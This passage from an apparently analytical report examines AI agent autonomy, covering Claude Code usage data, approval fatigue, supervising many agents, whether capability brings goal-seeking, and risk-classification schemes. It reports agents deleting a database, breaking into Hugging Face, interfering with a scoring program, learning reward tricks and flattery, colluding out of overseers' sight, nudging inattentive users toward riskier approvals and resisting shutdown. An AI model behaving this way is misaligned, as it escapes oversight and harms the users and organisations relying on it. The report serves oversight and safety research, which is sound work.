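The most detailed public data on agent autonomy come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

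The increase was gradual, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that people were giving the agent longer tasks or trusting it more, and is some evidence that autonomy can change separately from capability. But duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Both studies also show how use changes with experience, but the February study measured experience by how many sessions a person had completed, while in the later one Claude judged how well the person knew the subject of the task.

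| Measure | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Actions per prompt | About 5 (novices in the subject) | About 12 (experts in the subject) |

Experienced users automatically approve more actions than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The default settings matter too, because new users at the time had to approve each action unless they changed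 the settings.

The agent limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval accounted for 11%.

These records cover one company's product, which people use mainly for programming, and Claude made many of the classifications. The later study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Agents probably have the most autonomy in this kind of use, so the figures may understate how much people delegate.

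### When the methods disagree

Suppose three assessors examine an agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices. Each uses a different method and applies it correctly.

| Quantity | Method | Finding | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted autonomy | Code inspection | The agent must stop for a clerk's approval before each payment | 4 |
| Needed autonomy | Assisted test, with T at 95% | It reaches 95% only if a clerk also advises it on disputed invoices | 3 |
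| Exercised autonomy | Usage records | The clerk approves every payment within two seconds and never gives advice | Close to 5 |

An auditor who read only the code would believe that somebody was checking the payments. Comparing the results shows that the agent gets less help than it needs and will probably pay some disputed invoices wrongly. If the agent could have reached 95% alone, the clerk's approvals would mostly waste his time.

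Anthropic thinks real use tends towards this second kind of mismatch. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the stretches of work it reports last 45 minutes, while METR puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. A user who can't accept the 50% failure rate behind that time horizon also has good reason to stay involved.

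Anthropic also reports that the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff gave the agent more autonomy without getting worse results, but this doesn't show an overhang, because the agent may have needed less help by December.

### Approval without reading

Permitted and exercised autonomy can differ when people approve actions without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve them too, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

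An experiment gives stronger evidence that requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anybody checks. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in reducing interruptions.

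People seem to pay attention when a question gives them more to consider. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Asking users to make fewer but larger decisions might therefore produce more real oversight than asking them to approve every command.

Anthropic responded by replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The check became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It increases the agent's autonomy, since no person sees most of its actions, but it may well reduce the risk. A higher autonomy level is therefore not always more dangerous, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

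Hsu and colleagues would adjust an agent's autonomy rating to reflect what its supervisors actually do. If a bank's records show that staff approve almost everything by reflex, the agent would move to a higher autonomy tier, whatever its settings require. Signs of reflexive approval include quick decisions and few edits or rejections. A bank could also occasionally insert harmless but incorrect proposals, count how many the staff catch, and intercept any they approve. Hsu and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the thresholds in the field, and that workers would need protection from employers who used the results to punish them.

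Careless approval matters most when the agent has a goal that conflicts with the user's. Feng and colleagues point out that such an agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

### Many agents and one supervisor

A level describes one agent and its user, so it doesn't show how many agents the user is supervising. One agent that asks for approval every ten minutes is easy to supervise, but a user with 40 of them gets a request every 15 seconds on average, even though each agent is still at Level 4. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends that humans make decisions at set points, with monitoring, batch review and help from AI between those points.

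Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI. This creates a further problem, because two agents could collaborate at Level 2, constantly consulting each other, without any person knowing what they were doing. Each agent would have a modest autonomy level, even though the pair would be highly autonomous in the sense that matters for human oversight.

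Agents can also divide up an action that none of them could take alone. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. They propose testing the whole chain and recording what the agents can do together, because rating each agent separately would leave this out.

### Levels that hide the stakes

Two agents at the same level of autonomy can carry different risks. Hsu and colleagues compare a fully autonomous agent that can only read information with an agent that prepares a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. Judged by their actions alone, the agent with less autonomy is more dangerous, although access to sensitive data could make the other risky too. They therefore record actions separately from autonomy, in twelve classes based largely on how easily people can undo them. Drafting an email, for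 example, is fully reversible, while moving funds is not.

Anthropic found similar differences when it had Claude rate nearly a million actions by agents from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic could not always distinguish real work from simulations, so some of the actions may have been simulated. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible.

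Level 4 partly accounts for the stakes, because the agent has to ask before taking consequential actions. But someone must decide which actions are consequential. If the user lists them beforehand, the list may be incomplete, and if the agent decides, its judgement determines how much oversight it gets.

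## Does greater capability bring agency with it?

Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system will end up pursuing goals, whatever its makers intended. If so, an assessor could infer much about a system's agency from its capability score. Other researchers think that capability and agency go together today only because of how companies train and sell AI.

The link could be logical, or it could come from training or from markets. The difference matters to anyone who wants to break it.

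| Source of the link | What the claim means | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | A highly capable system without goals is impossible | Nothing |
| Training | Current methods of making systems capable also make them pursue goals | A different method |
| Markets | Customers pay more for systems that pursue goals, so companies build them | Laws, liability or a change in demand |

It is easy to argue for one of these claims and conclude another. For example, the success of coding agents is good evidence that customers want agents, but it doesn't show that a capable system without goals is impossible.

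### Defining intelligence by goals

The shortest argument for a logical link is a definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had given the same definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, and they expressed it as a formula:

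Intelligence(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If an agent earned 0.8 in an environment with a 1-bit description and 0.4 in one with a 3-bit description, these would add 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.45 to its score.

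The full sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, so the score is a theoretical measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, as the end point of machine intelligence. No computer could run AIXI, but real systems could come closer and closer to it.

By this definition, a more intelligent system is better at achieving goals, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins very well but does nothing else would score very low. Such a program can still exist and be just as capable at its job, because the definition only uses the word "intelligence" for something else. Legg and Hutter also collected definitions that don't mention goals, including "the ability to solve hard problems".

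The environment supplies the reward, so a score measures how well a system can pursue whatever goal it gets, which is mostly a matter of capability. Even a high score doesn't show what the system would do without a goal set for it, or whether it would do anything at all.

### Coherent choices and utility functions

A more elaborate argument starts from the cost of inconsistency. Suppose a customer will pay £1 to swap her tea for coffee, £1 to swap the coffee for juice, and £1 to swap the juice for tea. After three swaps she has her tea back and is £3 poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices obey a few rules of consistency, one can describe her as maximising expected utility:

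Expected utility(action) = the sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Here U is a utility function, as in MEG. According to the argument, a very capable system would not keep losing money as the customer does, so it would maximise some utility function and therefore have a goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. So having a utility function can't be evidence that a system is pursuing a goal in any sense that people should worry about.

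Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, looks for a probabilistic connection rather than a logical one. She points out that a system can be inconsistent by its own standards even if an outsider can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are sitting happily together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple in it settle their argument.

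Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant prefers both better memberships and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and a rival assistant without the fault would have an advantage. She thinks such corrections usually make a system more goal-directed, because a system that stops working against itself has more effect in one direction.

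This pressure toward consistency is plausible, but Grace doesn't know how strong it is. She notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also acts most clearly on systems that already have preferences. It could make a muddled agent effective, but it is much less clear that it could give goals to a system with none, unless the pressure came from the system's makers or competitors.

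### What the orthogonality thesis separates

The best-known argument for treating intelligence and goals as independent is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An extremely intelligent system might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows exceptions for very simple systems, which may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and for intelligent systems that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

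According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence and the content of its goals can vary independently. Every point on his imaginary graph of the two represents an agent that already has a goal, so someone could accept the whole thesis and still believe that every highly intelligent system must want something. It is therefore a mistake to cite the thesis as showing that capability and agency are independent.

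Bostrom also expects agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize that they are useful. Greater capability could therefore make an existing goal more dangerous, even if it never created a goal.

A better reason to think that capability doesn't require goals comes from the philosopher David Hume, whom Bostrom discusses. Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without some desire. For example, a person can know when a train leaves and not want to catch it. If Hume is right, a machine could in principle have an enormous number of accurate beliefs and no desires.

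Better prediction doesn't seem to require preferences about what happens. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like tomorrow, and a forecasting program's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It will average −0.61 if it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and −0.76 if it forecasts 90%. A program that leaned towards the weather it "preferred" would be less accurate, as long as its forecast couldn't change the weather.

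Planning may not need a goal either. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky says software such as Google Maps works in two steps. It calculates which route scores best, then displays the answer, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Google Maps wouldn't trick a driver into taking its route, because it doesn't choose what to display in order to get her there. In Karnofsky's view, programmers can usually separate the two steps, and a very capable AI could run in the same "tool mode".

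Given these arguments, the burden of proof is back on those who believe that capability and agency are logically linked. The arguments don't prove that a goal-free system could become as capable as an agent, since some abilities might be very hard to acquire without acting.

### Choosing what to compute and what to try

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues that "Agent AIs", which learn by trial and error and act for themselves, can outperform "Tool AIs", which only provide information for people to act on. His agents therefore have both agency and autonomy. He offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions, and it can do better where acting helps.

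The argument assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from its experiments. The proof also allows for the agent to do only as well as a non-agent, so the case that agents do better rests mostly on his examples of how choosing improves learning.

A neural network can make choices within a single calculation, such as concentrating on the relevant parts of a picture or spending longer on a hard question. A program can also choose what data to learn from. Suppose it has to find the melting point of a new material, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it gets results for randomly chosen temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand to find the melting point to within a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with each test, which takes ten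 tests. In simple problems like this, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

For some skills, examples collected without any aim are almost useless. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip a cup, so a recording of its movements would contain almost nothing about gripping. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. Gwern says that this took it to a professional level, and that it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never occurred in human games. He adds that a tool trained on experts' decisions may have learned dangerously little about unusual situations, since experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no record of what happens after one.

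The examples are good evidence that choosing helps, but many of them involve very little agency. A network that gives more weight to one part of a picture isn't trying to change anything outside itself. The melting-point program does choose tests that serve a goal, but the goal is to reduce its own uncertainty, and a fixed rule ("test the middle of the range") is enough to pursue it. The program doesn't need any goal about what people later build with the material. A scientist could also choose the temperatures herself and use a tool to interpret the results, though she would be slower.

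Language models are a partial counterexample to Gwern's argument. They acquire most of their broad knowledge by predicting existing text, without choosing what to read or trying anything out. The argument is stronger for abilities that depend on feedback from the world, such as controlling a robot or running a long project. These are also the abilities buyers most want agents for.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

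Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar argument about long projects in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, some people were reassured because language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact.

Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, without any claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it whatever gets in the way. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This is close to agency in the narrow sense. He thinks that long tasks require this kind of wanting because the world is too large and surprising for anyone to write a complete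 plan in advance. A system that switched to a new target at every setback would rarely finish anything.

He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its makers trained it to reach. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it gave them a mixture of desires for food, warmth and company, and they later invented birth control. If a system with the wrong target were very good at overcoming obstacles, it would also try to overcome people's attempts to switch it off.

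Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the LessWrong comments on the essay that a system might be excellent at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. If someone then asked about Y, it would answer just as helpfully. People could complete a long task by repeating the question whenever circumstances changed, even though the system never had a lasting aim. Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". In the harmless one, a user can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about danger depend on the other, in which the user can't change or test what the system wants.

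Another participant gave the example of a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop a person from turning over the board. Others replied that the whole system has to be considered. If software repeatedly prompts a goal-free model for the next step and carries out each answer, the combined system keeps steering towards a target even though the model inside doesn't.

Both sides can be right, because scaffolding can give a system agency that its model lacks. Soares is right that anything that reliably completes long tasks in a changing world, without a person redirecting it, must behave as if it has a goal. This almost follows from the description of the task. But the goal need not outlast the task, and the system need not resist someone who cancels it. A later reviewer of the essay pointed out that a system could want to finish a project but want even more to behave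 honestly while doing so.

Events since 2023 fit the main claim fairly well, since time horizons have grown enormously and OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were very persistent. The claim fits less well when individual models are compared. GPT-6 Astra kept to its permissions in OpenAI's test, unlike its less capable predecessor. It may pursue goals just as persistently but use only permitted methods. However, Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was distinct from performance in older models.

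Better evidence would need a measure that both sides accept. One participant in the 2023 discussion forecast that, by a specific date, AI would write novels as good as those in a typical bookshop without becoming broadly goal-directed. Readers could judge the novels, but another participant complained that nobody had defined how to tell whether the system was still a tool.

### How reinforcement learning produces agency

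Developers now train their leading models in a way that rewards the pursuit of goals, even if greater capability doesn't logically require it. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), uses this to explain the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate what people have written. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out, and the developers' software adjusts it to make behaviour that scores well more likely.

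During pretraining, the model is scored on predicting the next word of an existing text, so its prediction can't change what comes next. During reinforcement learning, the score can depend on what happens after the model acts. Reinforcement learning therefore favours actions for their effects, and agency means selecting actions on that basis.

Suppose a model attempts a faulty programming task 100 times. It stops at the first error in 90 attempts, scoring 0, and finds a way around the error in the other 10, scoring 1. Training then makes the behaviour in those 10 attempts more likely. After many rounds on many tasks, the model will seldom give up, although nobody told it to persist. If the scoring software can't distinguish a proper repair from a trick, the model will learn tricks as well.

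Bengio lists three uses of reinforcement learning, which probably don't all contribute equally to agency:

| Type of training | What earns a good score | What the model may learn to pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A correct answer that software can check | Reaching the answer |
| Agentic | A completed task, using tools or dealing with people | Changing something in the world |
| Alignment | Approval from human raters, or from AI trained to predict their ratings | Pleasing the raters |

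The goal of pleasing raters is especially vague, because people can approve of something false or harmful. Bengio says this is why chatbots flatter their users. He thinks models also acquire goals through imitation, since the people who wrote the training text had goals of their own. Self-preservation could come from either source, because it is useful for almost any goal and is a common theme in human writing.

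He concludes that we can predict what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, and that misbehaviour could become more severe as capability grows unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. He uses "seeking" to mean only that a system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. He presents the account as a set of hypotheses.

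The agents' interest in the scoring program in July 2026 is what we would expect from a rational goal-seeker. Other details fit less well, since the agents didn't need the attack to get full marks and many risked their own tasks to help others. They might have been imitating people, who also follow a crowd. But an account that explains selfish behaviour by reward and the rest by imitation could fit almost anything the agents might have done. A fairer test would compare models with the same pretraining but different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning.

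The result for GPT-6 Astra also limits how far the prediction can be extended. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the developers' scoring favours, which can include stopping when a task is impossible. So it is reasonable to expect this training to produce agency, but less safe to assume that the resulting misbehaviour must grow with capability. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wishing it.

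The link that training creates between capability and agency depends on which method developers choose. If they could reach the same capability while scoring predictions only for accuracy, the link would no longer hold.

### Why buyers pay for autonomy

Companies have a strong commercial reason to choose methods that produce agents. As Gwern puts it, people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about which route to drive.

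People are also slow. Suppose a person's checks take up a share h of the time a job needs, and AI does the rest s times faster than before. The whole job then speeds up by:

Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer gets when one of its parts is improved. If a person's checking takes half the time and the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole job gets only 1.98 times faster. However good the AI becomes, the job can't get more than twice as fast while the person stays. Each improvement in the AI makes the person's checking a larger share of the remaining time. Gwern argues that in high-speed financial trading, a firm that kept people in the process would be at a crippling disadvantage.

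Human involvement can also make a system's decisions worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. The human players once added a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

These are reasons to buy autonomy, which a system can have without much agency, as a robotic lawn mower does. Agency becomes valuable when the work is unpredictable. A company can't remove the supervisor from a complicated job unless the system can deal with surprises. It can't write instructions for surprises in advance, so it has to specify the result it wants and let the system find the means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the examples of asking an AI to increase customer satisfaction or optimise a manufacturing process, and argues that selection favours systems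 that can handle such tasks without constant direction.

A tool might even recommend that it be used as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more effective than anything else the person has, so the best plan could be to let the AI act. This could happen even if the tool has no wish to become an agent, as long as its answer is accurate and the user follows it.

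This is an argument about incentives, and some incentives favour less agency. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Replit presumably added its planning mode because customers will also pay for control. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, in Gwern's summary, argues that tools for narrow fields will win economically despite the advantages of agency. That may happen in fields such as protein prediction, where customers mainly need an accurate answer.

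Market pressure also applies to the finished product, not necessarily to every part of it. A company could sell an agent made from a goal-free model and scaffolding that supplies the goal. Customers would get the results they pay for, and the model would remain a tool whenever somebody ran it without the scaffolding. If this worked as well as training the model to act, companies would have less reason to use reinforcement learning on it. If it worked less well, a company that kept its model goal-free would lose business to a competitor that trained its model to act, unless a law or an agreement bound both.

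## How are the three combined into a judgement and into limits?

After rating a system's capability, agency and autonomy, an assessor usually has to combine the ratings into one decision, such as whether a company may release the system or how closely people must supervise it. The rule for combining the ratings can affect that decision as much as the ratings themselves.

### Three rules, three rankings

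The table below scores three invented systems from 1 to 10 on each dimension. The first is a model that knows a great deal about dangerous viruses but only answers questions. The second is a research agent that plans its own work but needs a person's approval for every step. The third is a fairly simple agent that settles refund claims for a shop, whose staff review its decisions every evening.

| Invented system | Capability | Agency | Autonomy | Sum | Product | Highest |
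|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus expert | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Research agent | 8 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 64 | 8 |
| Refund agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

If the assessor adds the scores, the research agent looks most dangerous. If she multiplies them, the refund agent does, and if she takes the highest score, the virus expert does.

Each rule suits a different idea of how harm happens. Adding the scores makes sense if each dimension is somewhat dangerous on its own, so that a low score on one can offset a high score on another. Multiplying them suits harms that need all three dimensions together, such as an agent escaping human control unaided. Taking the highest score suits harms that need only one. For example, the virus expert could help someone make a weapon even though it has no goals and never acts alone. An assessor who worries about both misuse and loss of control should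 judge them separately, because no single rule fits both.

Another problem with multiplying is that the scores have no natural zero. On a scale from 0 to 9, every score would be one point lower, though the systems would be the same. The sums and highest scores would still rank the systems in the same order, but the products for the virus expert and the research agent would both fall to zero.

### Schemes that take the highest score

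The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is for organisations that build their own agents, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include its autonomy, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and how easily people can reverse its actions. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension, whatever its average, or if it has the highest of the five autonomy levels. A typical decision-support system, which advises someone such as a doctor but leaves the decision to her, averages only 1.42 but is classed as high-risk because it may handle regulated data such as medical records.

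The reasoning is that no number of harmless properties should offset a dangerous one. However, the resulting tiers don't separate systems very well. Of the seven typical kinds of agent that the framework scores, four are rated high risk, three medium and none low. A single debatable score can also change an agent's tier. Agents that buy and sell get a 1 for authority to act, although the scoring guide reserves a 1 for systems that only read or advise, and gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. With a 3, these agents would move from medium to high risk.

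Users of TrustX also check their system against six properties, such as having a goal and adapting to feedback, to see how agentic it is in this broad sense. Neither the result nor any measure of skill affects the tier, so two agents with the same permissions get the same tier even if one is much more persistent and better at finding security flaws. A group of agents gets the tier of its riskiest member. That may be too low, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved more together than one of them probably could have alone.

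Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into tiers that determine who may have them. Anyone could download a Tier 1 system, which is meant for learning. Users of Tier 2 systems would have to register as capability rose, and only vetted organisations could use Tier 3 systems. A system goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its intended use and demonstrated safety. The autonomy scale runs from level 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to level 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even when its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

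Toh and Jain's reason is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction, but their rule involves no multiplication. A system just below the Tier 3 boundary on all four measures stays in Tier 2, but a weak model that sorts and cancels newsletters unattended for weeks could end up in Tier 3 alongside the most advanced models. A downloadable model's autonomy is also hard to rate in advance, because anyone who has the model can add scaffolding and leave it running.

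### Starting from what an agent can do

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, rate individual risks instead of whole systems. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which unfortunately is also called ARC, begins with a list of what an agent can do, such as run code, make payments or search the web. They call these actions capabilities, but the list depends on the agent's tools, so it includes what other authors would call affordances. (They use "affordances" for the agent's components and design.)

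Each action brings a set of known risks. An organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and has to deal with those that reach both of its cut-offs. Khoo and colleagues give two invented examples:

| Invented agent | Risks that apply | Cut-off for impact | Cut-off for likelihood | Risks that need a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher that searches the web and writes reports | 38 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
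| Coding agent for people who can't program | 48 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

One risk is that the coding agent will delete a database. This scores 3 for impact, because the agent works only on test versions of applications, and 4 for likelihood, because Replit's agent had already deleted one.

Such a list is more useful to an engineer than a tier, because it shows what to fix. For the researcher, the ten remaining risks lead to 17 specific controls. Using two cut-offs has a serious drawback, though. A catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would need no response in either example, while a moderate problem with scores of 3 and 4 would. An organisation might well rate loss of control as catastrophic but rare, and then drop it from the list.

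### Using capability as a ceiling

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil compare an AI agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. They rate the agent from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for how much autonomy the company allows it, without calculating a combined score. At A1, a person starts every task. At A2, the agent only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and at A4 it works towards a goal without anyone approving the individual steps. At A5, people set only the policies.

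The capability level limits the permission level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, choose a lower permission level. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems. On request, one of them finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, looks for the cause in the logs and starts a repair job. Each agent inside it rates only C3, but together they plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, so the whole system rates C4. The company runs it at A3, with a supervisor who approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other programs depend on. Supervised repairs are acceptable because staff can check the results independently and reverse them.

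The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It rates C3, so it could act under supervision, but the company allows it only A2, which means it recommends and the engineers decide. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement and have no independent source to check them against. A mistake can also be permanent, since nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

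The company held both systems one level below the ceiling, mainly because of how easily people could notice and reverse a mistake. These cases show that an organisation can separate capability from permission in practice. Finding out whether doing so prevents accidents would require comparing these systems with similar ones that had more autonomy.

The ceiling is sensible when the main danger is that an agent will do its job badly, but less so when failure does little harm. For example, a thermostat would presumably rate C1, so under this rule somebody would have to start it each time the room got cold. Zheng and colleagues say that a company may give a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, but that is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling.

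The four schemes treat the three dimensions as follows:

| Scheme | Capability | Agency | Autonomy | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustX | No score for skill | Displayed, but no effect on the tier | One of twelve scores, plus a level from 1 to 5 | One top score means high risk |
| Toh and Jain | One of four measures | No measure | One of four measures | The highest measure sets the tier |
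| Khoo and colleagues | A list of possible actions, tools included | Partly, as the ability to plan and manage goals | Part of the definition of capability | A risk counts if it reaches both cut-offs |
| Zheng and colleagues | C1 to C5 | Inside the capability levels | A1 to A5, as permission | Capability limits permission, and a risk review can lower it |

None of the four schemes adjusts its result for a separate measure of how persistently a system pursues a goal. This is understandable, because assessors still have no well-tested way to measure persistence outside simple tasks. But it means that a company could rate an agent correctly under all four schemes and not learn whether the agent would try to get around the resulting limits.

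### Company frameworks and EU law

The largest AI companies' safety frameworks are based mainly on capability. Toh and Jain describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in versions from 2023 to 2025. Each defines capability thresholds, such as how much help a model could give with a dangerous task. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen security and restrict how it releases the model. In these versions, the companies also committed to pause if their safeguards fell behind.

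Capability is a practical basis for such rules because a company can test it before release. It also suits rules against misuse, where the user supplies the goal. It is a poorer guide to what a model will do of its own accord. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was both more capable and better behaved than its predecessor. Rules that apply only at release also don't cover harm done earlier, as when agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

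Such rules can treat autonomy as an ability by setting the threshold at whether a model could do something dangerous without help. That threshold would miss the agent Feng and colleagues describe, which needs only a single click of approval.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers and sets binding obligations for those in the high-risk tier. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, these include keeping automatic logs and giving the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. Logs are especially useful for autonomous agents because they let people reconstruct what happened while nobody was watching. But TrustX criticises the Act for not considering agents, which were not yet common when legislators wrote it.

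The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation stands in for capability, and companies can work it out before they train the model. Toh and Jain consider it a coarse measure, because better methods keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. They would use it only to set a minimum level of caution. Training computation also doesn't indicate how much autonomy or access a copy of the model will have.

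The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is closer to this report's separation of dimensions because, as CSET noted, it also covers propensities and affordances. A company that takes this seriously has to test how a model behaves in realistic conditions and state which tools it assumed the model would have. It still has to decide how to combine these factors, and two companies could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

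### The case against full autonomy

Someone who judges a system too risky can limit its autonomy, its access or its ability. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for the most sweeping limit on autonomy.

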